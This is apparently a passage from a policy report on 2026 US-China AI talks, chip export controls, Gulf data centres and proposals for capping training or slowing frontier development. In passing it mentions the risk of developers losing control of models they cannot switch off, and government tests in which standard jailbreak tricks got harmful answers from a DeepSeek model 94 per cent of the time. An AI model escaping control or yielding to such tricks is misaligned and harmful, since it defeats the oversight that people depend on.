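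The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it, so either can now hold the other to the wording. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more, but it is much harder to hold anyone to, because a Chinese official accused of breaking it could reply that his government had never announced it.

Even a written version would be difficult to verify, because an outsider who watches drones attack cannot see whether an officer approved each target. The understanding could also conflict with the Pentagon's growing use of autonomous weapons. On 30 September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, Frudd reports, and two bills meant to protect human judgement in the use of military AI had not passed Congress. A Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, already required "appropriate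 levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording leaves commanders a good deal of freedom, and the American armed forces would have nothing to change if Trump and Xi meant no more than the directive requires.

### The declaration with Putin

Trump and Xi could have put the understanding in writing the same day. That afternoon they met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and the three governments published a joint declaration. The White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries each issued their own version, and the versions differed mainly in the order of the countries, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026).

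Ozimek describes four points, none of which concerns AI. The leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, called for reform of the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined fuel, and defended the immunity of state officials from international courts. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 Geneva statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) describes the same points and reports Putin's remark that nobody would be forced to comply.

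Unlike the other two accounts, Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* says that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on trade, AI and regional conflicts. It quotes no text for this, and may be describing only what they discussed. The other two accounts are more detailed, so the declaration probably does not mention AI.

A sentence on human control of nuclear weapons would have extended Biden and Xi's pledge to Russia, which did not take part in the Lima meeting. China had already accepted the wording, and the United States, Russia and China have the largest nuclear arsenals in the world. The governments may have had a reason for leaving it out that none of them has made public, or nobody may have thought of it.

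### What Washington wants

Trump wants to keep the American lead, and until November he mostly spoke as if any restraint would endanger it. He had called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. On the morning of the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", that this was China's position too, and that the American guardrail was the Department of Justice. Two days later he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He claimed a lead of at least a year and, according to CBS News, added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

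In Shenzhen he rejected "globalist regulation", but he sounded more willing to make rules with Xi. After the summit he told Aishah Hasnie of Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, according to Frudd. He added the condition that no rule should "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

The remarks are more consistent than they first appear. Trump objects to rules written by many governments and to rules that would make American companies lose their lead. He has not ruled out a bilateral agreement with China that preserves that lead. An incident channel would easily meet those conditions, and shared testing methods might too. A cap on training probably would not, because it would stop the leading country first and give the other time to catch up. It could also lower the value of American companies, which depends on the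 next models they expect to build.

Bessent defends this position on security grounds. He argues that the best protection against attacks by dangerous models is to have better ones, so a country that slowed down would leave itself exposed. This argument has some force as long as China refuses inspection, because an American president could not tell whether China had slowed down too. But it would justify racing under almost any conditions, and it does not address the danger that a company might lose control of its own most advanced model. Moving faster would not obviously reduce that danger, and could leave less time for testing.

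Neither Trump nor Bessent has described a joint regulation, so "moderate" could mean anything from a voluntary code to a licence.

### What Beijing wants

Xi has been more consistent but hardly more specific. At the White House in September, he said both countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. He did not say what rules or safeguards he had in mind, according to EdexLive's *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping place superintelligence and human control over AI*. He used nearly the same words in Shenzhen two months later.

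Xi's other theme is cooperation. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that he told Trump the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He also proposed that they jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The second phrase in the quotation is presumably aimed at export controls on chips, which Washington tightened again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump's refusal to "open it up" is a direct reply. Cooperation of this kind would help the country that is behind, whatever its other effects.

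Beijing's view of slowing down is less clear. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), Al Jazeera's report on the September summit, says that both presidents had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry for a slower pace. Trump said much the same about China in his post, but neither source gives a statement by Xi to that effect. Xi's own remarks suggest that he opposes a slowdown, because he compared the competition to a race in which each country tries to catch up with the other, and a country that is behind is unlikely to ask for a halt. Still, the evidence that Xi has rejected a slowdown is weaker than the evidence that Trump has, since Trump has said so repeatedly in public.

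The phrase "human control", which Xi favours, could mean that an officer approves an attack, that a company can switch off its model, or that the state supervises the company. A limit on training could serve the second purpose by stopping developers from building models they could not switch off. No Chinese official has publicly made that argument. Accepting foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres would be a much larger concession than endorsing human control.

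CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* rightly calls Xi's tone more measured than Trump's, but that does not mean China is closer to accepting a limit. Trump has at least said what he will not give up for one, whereas Xi has not yet had to say what human control would require him to give up.

### Where the results stand

On this reference's scale, the talks have reached the second of the six levels.

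| Meeting | Result on AI | Who has confirmed it | Level of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Talks between officials | Both governments | Channel, which officials used once |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments | Statement |
| Busan, October 2025 | No agreement | Not applicable | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Intention to hold a formal dialogue | China's foreign ministry | Statement |
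| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments | Channel, not known to be working |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions | Bessent | Statement |

The dialogue could become a standing body if officials met regularly between summits, but one exchange alongside a trade negotiation does not make it one. The closest the governments have come to a defined obligation is setting a date for the next exchange, which commits them only to talk.

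In both 2023 and 2026, official talks on AI started only after the presidents met. The first time, officials met only once, and the presidents' next success came on a subject that the officials had apparently not discussed. Xi and Trump's decision in May 2026 led to an exchange in about four months instead of six, and to a text that both governments published. Frequent summits may explain the difference, though they also let officials put off hard questions until the next meeting. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.

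In Shenzhen the presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The article does not say whether the plan will cover AI. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The trade truce expires less than four weeks later, so Bessent and He, who would also have to finish the incident channel, are likely to arrive thinking about tariffs.

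## Chips and data centres in leaders' bargains

Leaders already make deals about compute, but they have not agreed to limit training. Almost all of these deals concern who may buy compute and on what terms, rather than how much anyone may use to train one model.

A chip passes through several countries before a developer trains an AI model on it. Nvidia and a few other companies, most of them American, design the chips. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. American export rules still apply to these chips because the factories depend on American technology. Data centre owners use the chips themselves or rent them out over the internet, often to customers abroad.

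Governments can intervene at any stage of the chip supply chain, with different effects. Refusing to sell a rival chipmaking machines slows its chip production for years. A ban on selling it chips works sooner, but smugglers can get around it. Access to rented chips is the easiest to cut off, because the customer never holds them.

### Chipmaking machines

In October 2022 the United States barred its companies from selling China the machines needed to make advanced chips. The ban would have achieved little if Chinese factories could buy substitutes from ASML in the Netherlands or from Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan. Joe Biden discussed the subject at the White House with the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, on 13 January 2023 and with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, four days later. Officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January.

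They published no text. Japan and the Netherlands each wrote a national rule that did not name China. Japan required licences for 23 kinds of equipment from July 2023. The Dutch rule took effect in September and covered ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, which are one generation behind its extreme-ultraviolet machines. The Dutch government had kept the extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, when American officials pressed it to do so during Rutte's visit to Donald Trump.

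The delay between the understanding and the Dutch rule gave Chinese factories seven months to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML attributed part of the rise to earlier orders that it could not fill until then. A cap on training announced months in advance would probably cause a similar rush, with developers starting their largest runs before it took effect.

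It is unclear how much the leaders contributed. Officials had been negotiating for months, and Washington could threaten to extend its rules to foreign machines with American parts, as it did for some older ASML models that October. But ASML was one of Europe's most valuable companies, and a trade official could hardly have decided alone to restrict its sales in one of its largest markets. The three governments' rules still don't fully match. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that a US House committee advanced a bill in 2026, the MATCH Act, to align allied controls on equipment with American ones.

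An unpublished understanding among three governments thus led to enforceable law within eight months, which none of the large AI summits has done. The governments had an easier task, though, because they did not need the consent of the country they were restricting. They gave up sales, but none of them limited its own chips or let in an inspector.

### Data centres in the Gulf

Trump made his largest deal on access to compute during his tour of the Gulf in May 2025. On 15 May he and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the campus's planned size as 10 square miles and 5 gigawatts. That could power about five million H100 chips, at 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips.

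The Emirati company G42 would build the campus, and only American cloud companies and other approved providers could use the computing power. The two governments promised to strengthen checks on customers and to stop anyone from diverting the technology. These terms determine who may train models there but not how large the models may be.

In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. When Washington eased its export rules for the UAE in July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-licensing agency, said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

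The July rule gave the Emirati government, G42 and G42's cloud division, Core42, access to advanced chips without individual licences. Eight American companies received the same access for their Emirati data centres. G42 and Core42 will have to reapply if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule does not explain how they would do that. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a condition and did not know whether to take it seriously.

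Saudi Arabia, which Trump visited on the same tour, has narrower access to American chips than the UAE. In 2025 Washington approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to the UAE's G42 and the same number to Saudi Arabia's Humain. June Park, a political economist, explains in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) that the UAE has since gained a standing exemption, while Saudi Arabia depends on a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. She attributes the difference partly to the UAE's closer defence ties and partly to its export enforcement, which Washington can follow more easily because an American export control officer is stationed there.

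Construction has gone more slowly than the announcement might suggest. The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, and its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. An executive of Khazna, the company building it, said in August that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed, and everything beyond it was still only planned.

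The war with Iran also changed the plans. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that officials then began to redesign the later phases as a network of smaller sites across the country, some underground. Scattered and buried data centres are safer from missiles but would be harder for inspectors to find and count.

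Even the first 200 megawatts could power about 200,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in under five months at the speed assumed earlier. A cap on training that bound only data centres in the United States and China would not cover this capacity. However, the US government already knows who receives the chips, has an officer in the country and has set a date on which G42's access expires. An agreement on training would need similar arrangements.

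So far Washington has used access to chips for other purposes. The July rule cites the UAE's help in the war against Iran and its investments in America as reasons for better treatment. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Democratic members of Congress have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals, EnterpriseAM reports. Even if it did not, other governments may doubt that access to chips depends on security.

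### Chips for China

Since early 2025, the United States has changed its policy on sales of two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200, to China several times. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the American export limits of the time. Export rules compare chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. The H200 is much more powerful, with a TPP of about 15,800 compared with about 2,400 for the H20.

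| Date | American decision | Nearest Trump–Xi meeting |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | To require a licence for the H20 | None until October |
| July 2025 | To allow sales of the H20 again | Three months before Busan |
| December 2025 | To allow sales of the H200 | 39 days after Busan |
| May 2026 | To clear about ten Chinese buyers of the H200 | Reported during the Beijing meeting |
| 31 May 2026 | To confirm that the limits cover Chinese companies abroad | 16 days after Beijing |
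| 16 November 2026 | To restrict the renting of chips to Chinese companies | Three days before Shenzhen |

The reversal of July 2025 was openly a trade concession. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that Washington had included the H20 in its deal with China over rare-earth magnets. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also met Trump shortly before the reversal. In August Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

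Trump announced the H200 decision on social media on 8 December. He said that he had told Xi Jinping, who had responded positively, and that the US government would take 25 per cent. Neither government mentioned any Chinese promise about AI in return. The Commerce Department put the decision into effect the next month through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of refusal for such licences with case-by-case review.

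Few sales followed. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Nvidia had delivered none by late that month, according to Fudan University. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and the Chinese side feared that someone there might tamper with them or install a way to control them remotely. Trump's explanation was that China wanted to develop its own chips. On 20 November Bessent said that there was still "a paucity of orders" and that the H200 remained the best chip China could license, according to The Straits Times.

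Trump was probably not saving chips to exchange for Xi's promises on AI. He made his two largest concessions between their meetings, and no known promise on AI accompanied either. Accounts of the Beijing meeting conflict. Trump first told reporters that chip controls "didn't come up" and then that they did, while his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they were not a major topic. The reported clearances may have been meant to improve the mood in Beijing, but the guidance two weeks later confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence wherever they are located (Wise, 2026, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*).

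### The controls of November 2026

By then many Chinese companies had little need to import the best American chips, because they could rent them abroad. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, far above what their economies would suggest, as Washington tightened its limits on exports to China. American rules forbade exports "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly address whether renting out computing time counted.

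Under a rule the Commerce Department released on 16 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The rule also covers companies from Macau and a group of other countries that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centres that already rent out this much have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing future exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts systems that only recommend products or content to online customers.

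Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, they would take 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore works much like the chip limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, except that its limit is almost 50 times higher, applies only to rented chips and binds only companies from the restricted countries. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of several separate sites, but it could not easily combine them for one large training run because the rule counts linked data centres together.

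The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers more likely than most countries to let chips leak to restricted buyers. American companies are exempt if they report on their shipments. Exporters everywhere must find out whether a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must assume it needs a licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exporters who comply will build up records of who uses large numbers of chips abroad, which inspectors could one day use.

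The rule can also cover chips already abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre's owner needs a new American authorisation if the centre starts renting computing time to Chinese companies above the limit. If the owner ignores this requirement, Washington can refuse to let it buy more chips, but cannot switch off the ones it has.

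The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. American politics may explain the date better than a wish to send Xi a message, since the administration was under pressure to act regardless of the summit. Bessent had said that four government agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, and that Lutnick's Commerce Department had not done so. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* recounts that Huang then resigned from Nvidia after reports of his affair with a Megaspeed employee.

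The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury, Bessent's department, therefore helped write the restriction on Chinese companies while leading the AI dialogue with the Chinese government.

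The rule may not survive in its present form. The bureau had earlier advised companies that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had asked Congress for a law to change that. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that the bureau may be claiming a power it had thought it lacked. A court could rule that the bureau lacks this power, or a later president could rewrite the rule. Xi would therefore have reason to give less weight to a promise to relax controls that might lapse anyway.

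### Pax Silica

The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries in the supply chain. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain signed its declaration at the start, and the UAE and India joined early in 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the group had 24 signatories after a second meeting in June 2026. Ten of them were new, including the Netherlands, Germany and the European Union. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

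The declaration is not binding. It encourages signatories to work together on supply chains but does not require them to adopt particular export controls or limit their own compute. At the June meeting, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI growth. On this reference's scale, Pax Silica is a statement with some features of a standing body, since it has regular meetings and a little money.

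Membership does not protect a country from American controls either. Singapore was among the first to sign, but in November the United States added it to the list of countries where advanced chips can be exported only with a licence. The UAE obtained its privileges through its own deal with Trump.

The group's most useful work for a training agreement may be a small project in Panama. The State Department plans to fund a system that records the origin of shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals and links this information to existing port and customs records. It will begin in Panamanian ports and may spread to other members. The system is meant to speed up deliveries, but a reliable record of chip shipments would also help anyone compiling a register. China would have little reason to trust records kept by a group that excludes it.

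### Should chips be exchanged for limits on training?

Washington could offer to license more or better chips if Beijing accepted a cap on training and let inspectors check it. This would be issue linkage, which widened the range of possible agreements at the Bonn summit in 1978. Offering chips also has an advantage over offering lower tariffs, because the Chinese AI companies restricted by the cap would be the ones that gained from the chips.

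The offer would be worth less if China doesn't want the chips. Weak demand for the H200 suggests that it may not. According to Fudan University, domestic suppliers accounted for more than 41 per cent of AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025. But Chinese companies rented enough computing power abroad to alter the trade figures of four countries, so they evidently want American chips. The Chinese government seems more worried about depending on a supplier that can cut it off, and more H200s on the same conditions would do little to change its mind. It might value newer chips, or the machines to make its own, but Washington is least willing to sell those. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to a country that could copy it and move ahead.

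Sold chips also cannot be recalled, and they keep working for years. A government that accepted a cap in return for chips could abandon the cap at any time and keep using the chips. If all ten approved companies each bought their full 75,000 H200s and pooled them, China could train a model with 10^27 FLOP in about 39 days, at the speed assumed earlier.

Washington could deliver the chips in stages, after each successful round of inspections. The first 75,000 would need almost 13 months to reach 10^27 FLOP, which would leave time to notice a violation and stop the next delivery. It could instead offer China rented computing power in a third country where both sides had inspectors, and end the rental if China broke the cap. The licences created in November would allow this in principle, since officials review them case by case. However, the easier it is to withdraw access, the less China will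 give in return. Fudan University argues that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on supplies it considers unstable or insecure. A bargain would need access that Washington could cut off only in response to a violation, and China has no grounds to believe that an American president would respect that limit.

A further objection is that security rules lose credibility when governments trade them for concessions. The Dutch and Japanese governments gave up sales of chipmaking machines to China because Washington told them that advanced chips in Chinese hands were dangerous. They have reason to doubt that danger if Washington will allow sales of the chips in exchange for magnets and a quarter of the revenue. Allies will be harder to persuade to make such sacrifices in future, and Beijing may learn to wait for better terms.

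This objection applies more strongly to the deals of 2025 than to an exchange for limits on training. In arms control, governments routinely give up one source of security for another. If a chip rule exists because China might train a dangerous model, a verified promise not to train one justifies relaxing the rule in a way that a payment to the Treasury does not. But the deals already made weaken the case for a better one, since Washington has used the H20 and H200 to settle other issues and has less left to offer.

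More chips would also make a cap harder to check. If 1 per cent of 750,000 chips disappeared from the register, the missing 7,500 could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about four days. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so they would matter much less under a cap at that level. Legal sales leave records of serial numbers and buyers, while smuggling leaves none, so a bargain that replaced smuggling with registered sales might make the register more accurate even as the number of chips grew. That would depend on China accepting chips that report their location or undergo inspection. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained such features, which they treated as a threat.

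MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep chips out of the talks. They want technical experts from both governments to exchange methods of testing and controlling models, without making either side's safety measures depend on a concession from the other. They reject giving China more powerful chips in return for restraint on its open-source models. They also warn Washington against using safety talks, as it uses export controls, to limit what Chinese AI models can do. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes instead for an agreement that constrains both countries' AI. He also wants to keep export controls out of the talks, but he would tighten them.

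China links American chip restrictions to the AI dialogue. Its delegation used the 2024 Geneva talks to protest against the restrictions, and Fudan University calls chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the dialogue. An American delegation can decline to discuss chips, but China can still decide how much to cooperate based on Washington's recent actions against Chinese companies.

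The events of 2026 suggest that governments can keep chip exports out of negotiations over modest agreements. Beijing agreed to the incident channel in September although it still could not buy the best American chips, and Xi still met Trump three days after the November rule. But China gave up little for either the channel or the reported understanding on military AI. Experts can also compare testing methods without discussing chips. A cap on training, however, would directly limit what China could do with its chips, while export controls limit how many it has. Chinese negotiators would be unlikely to accept a cap without asking what would happen to the controls. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty deals with both together by normally allowing chip sales only to members.

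## Competing proposals for what leaders should do next

Most of the advice analysts offered Trump and Xi in 2026 stops well short of a cap on training. Some want the two governments to talk without signing anything, and a few want a binding treaty immediately. The analysts disagree about how far ahead the United States is, how much time remains before AI becomes very hard to control, whether anyone could verify compliance with an agreement, and how likely China would be to cheat.

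### Talking without bargaining

The R Street Institute asks the least of leaders. It would let officials compare their worries about AI, set up crisis channels and look for a consensus on military AI. It takes the Cold War hotline as its model because the hotline kept adversaries in touch during crises, not because it produced treaties. It fears that regular talks will gradually lead to binding commitments, especially with finance ministries in charge. As of late November, however, the Treasury had agreed to nothing with China that restrained an American company.

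Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power. On that view, a limit on AI would harm the United States even if China complied, because the United States would give up power it expects to gain.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, would add an exchange of technical practice, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would share methods of testing models for dangerous abilities. He accepts that this would sometimes help a rival, but thinks Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable.

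Sheehan does not expect the two sides to trust each other. An American official could not take a Chinese colleague's word that Beijing was testing for some danger, but could often tell from a long technical conversation whether the Chinese side had thought seriously about it. That judgment is more modest than the insight into character that leaders hope to gain at summits, and probably more reliable. Sheehan rejects bargains partly because officials who adopt safety measures only as a concession will do the work half-heartedly.

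Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, suggest that the two governments discuss how to run tests but not the results. In one kind of test, people with varying expertise work in a secure laboratory, and researchers measure whether an AI model helps them make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous substance. The governments could compare laboratory rules and the choice of stand-ins without revealing how their experts get a model to give forbidden answers.

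China has more to contribute than it had at the Geneva talks of 2024. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas of risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his own company's. But Knight and Singer also cite American government tests in which standard tricks got harmful answers from a DeepSeek model 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. Chinese developers would probably learn more than American ones from an exchange at first, at least about safeguards.

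MacCarthy and Schonander model their proposal on the 2024 Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons. The two leaders negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each had his own reasons for it and did not make it conditional on the other's. This approach works for a rule both governments would follow anyway, but under a cap on training, each government's restraint would have to depend on the other's. Sheehan concedes that the parallel approach might not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

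### Red lines and the rules for ships

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants a "crisis management mechanism" as well as an exchange. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his list of subjects for red lines: cyber operations that use AI, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models, and the use of models by third parties. The governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as crossing each line, which MacCarthy and Schonander think is unrealistic until the two sides trust each other a little more.

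logogram (2026), in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, asks only for a dedicated line for urgent warnings. Governments might use it when an autonomous system malfunctions, when criminals steal a leading model, or when a hacked AI system attacks power grids or hospitals. China-US Focus doubts that such a hotline would be worth much, given how earlier crisis lines between the two countries performed.

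In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings on a narrow agenda, so that officials already know each other when something goes wrong. They draw on a 1998 agreement under which the American and Chinese defence ministries consult on safety at sea. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the American negotiators borrowed from the text of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, but avoided its name because they thought it too reminiscent of the Cold War. The 1972 agreement required the two countries' warships and aircraft to signal their manoeuvres and not to simulate attacks on each other. The two navies also met every year to review complaints.

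The later agreement, from 1998, has a mixed record. In March 2009 Chinese vessels harassed an American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*, in the South China Sea, and FAS (2009) judged the agreement inadequate for the dispute. The governments disagreed about whether the ship had a right to be there, which no rule about safe distances could settle. China also cancelled the maritime meeting in 2022 over Taiwan. Still, the meetings resumed in 2024, which was better than officials having to set up a new forum.

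AI would be a harder subject for such meetings. A captain can see and photograph a gun pointed at his ship, but an official whose hospitals are under attack by an AI system may not learn for weeks who built the system, who was running it, or whether anyone intended the attack. The annual meetings might therefore be easier to copy than the rules.

### Widening the lead first

McGuire led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he wants both countries to accept limits eventually. In May 2026 he put the American lead in AI at eight months and argued that China would accept no real limit as long as it thought it could catch up. He would tighten export controls until the lead reached 18 or 24 months. He thinks Xi might then fear American AI enough to accept limits on China's models in return for "modest constraints" on American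 ones.

McGuire says no agreement made now could be verified, but he expects China to comply with a later one because superior American models would help Washington detect cheating. He does not explain how those models would find a hidden training run. The United States would also have less reason to accept constraints once it was two years ahead, and Trump already rejects rules that might make American companies lose their lead.

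Triolo objects that tighter controls could antagonise China and so endanger the safety talks, as Domino Theory reports. The November limits on renting chips did not stop Xi from meeting Trump, which counts against this objection. But McGuire's plan would need Xi to make a concession on training, and he made none that is known. A column in Townhall (2026) claims that the 2024 talks produced nothing because Washington had no leverage, and that it has some now. Yet the United States was also ahead in 2024 and had already restricted chip sales.

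McGuire thinks Chinese leaders also lack an experience like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He says nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing of substance before the crisis, and that within nine months of it the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. This slightly overstates the contrast, because both had joined the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on the continent and let members inspect each other's stations. McGuire does not want to wait for an AI disaster to change minds, and nobody could be sure that people would survive the first one.

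### Slowing down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, and wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for one (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

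According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI developers increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to competitors, who would build the dangerous model anyway. This is why the companies want governments involved.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Only the last clearly needs heads of government, though competing companies might want a government's permission before agreeing to slow down together.

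The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) turned the idea into five requests for the September talks. The think tank argued that the two governments did not need to trust each other as long as both feared losing control of AI. An AI system that caused chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's rule, and Beijing may worry most that an American company will release a model hastily.

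| Request for September 2026 | Result by late November |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" | Agreed in principle, not known to be working |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" | None published |
| A working group on pacing, with a date | A general dialogue with a date, but no mention of pacing |
| A declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | None |
| A joint presidential statement on loss of control | None |

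The talks fulfilled the request that required the least from either country. On 8 September, Bessent had ruled out a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress notes that this could be an opening, since he might change his mind if China agreed to pause. It could also be an excuse, in which case he would still reject a pause whatever China offered.

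Many Chinese observers distrust the companies' motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that days before calling for a slowdown in June, Anthropic reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. In May, Anthropic had published *2028* (2026), which calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants everyone to slow down while America stays ahead, but China has no reason to like that.

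The most far-reaching proposals call for a treaty now. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged Trump to secure a strong one during Xi's September visit. Some advocates want the treaty to restrict development only once models come close to threatening the world. Scher and colleagues have drafted one that would cap training immediately. They believe its measures would be sufficient if governments adopted them today but warn that progress in AI could weaken them. They can therefore argue that delay makes an agreement harder to enforce, while McGuire thinks one would be easier to reach if America first used the time to pull ahead.

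### Where the premises conflict

| Proposal | American lead | Time left | Checking an agreement | Risk of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk, sign nothing (R Street) | Limits would let rivals catch up | No deadline given | Nearly impossible | High and hard to detect |
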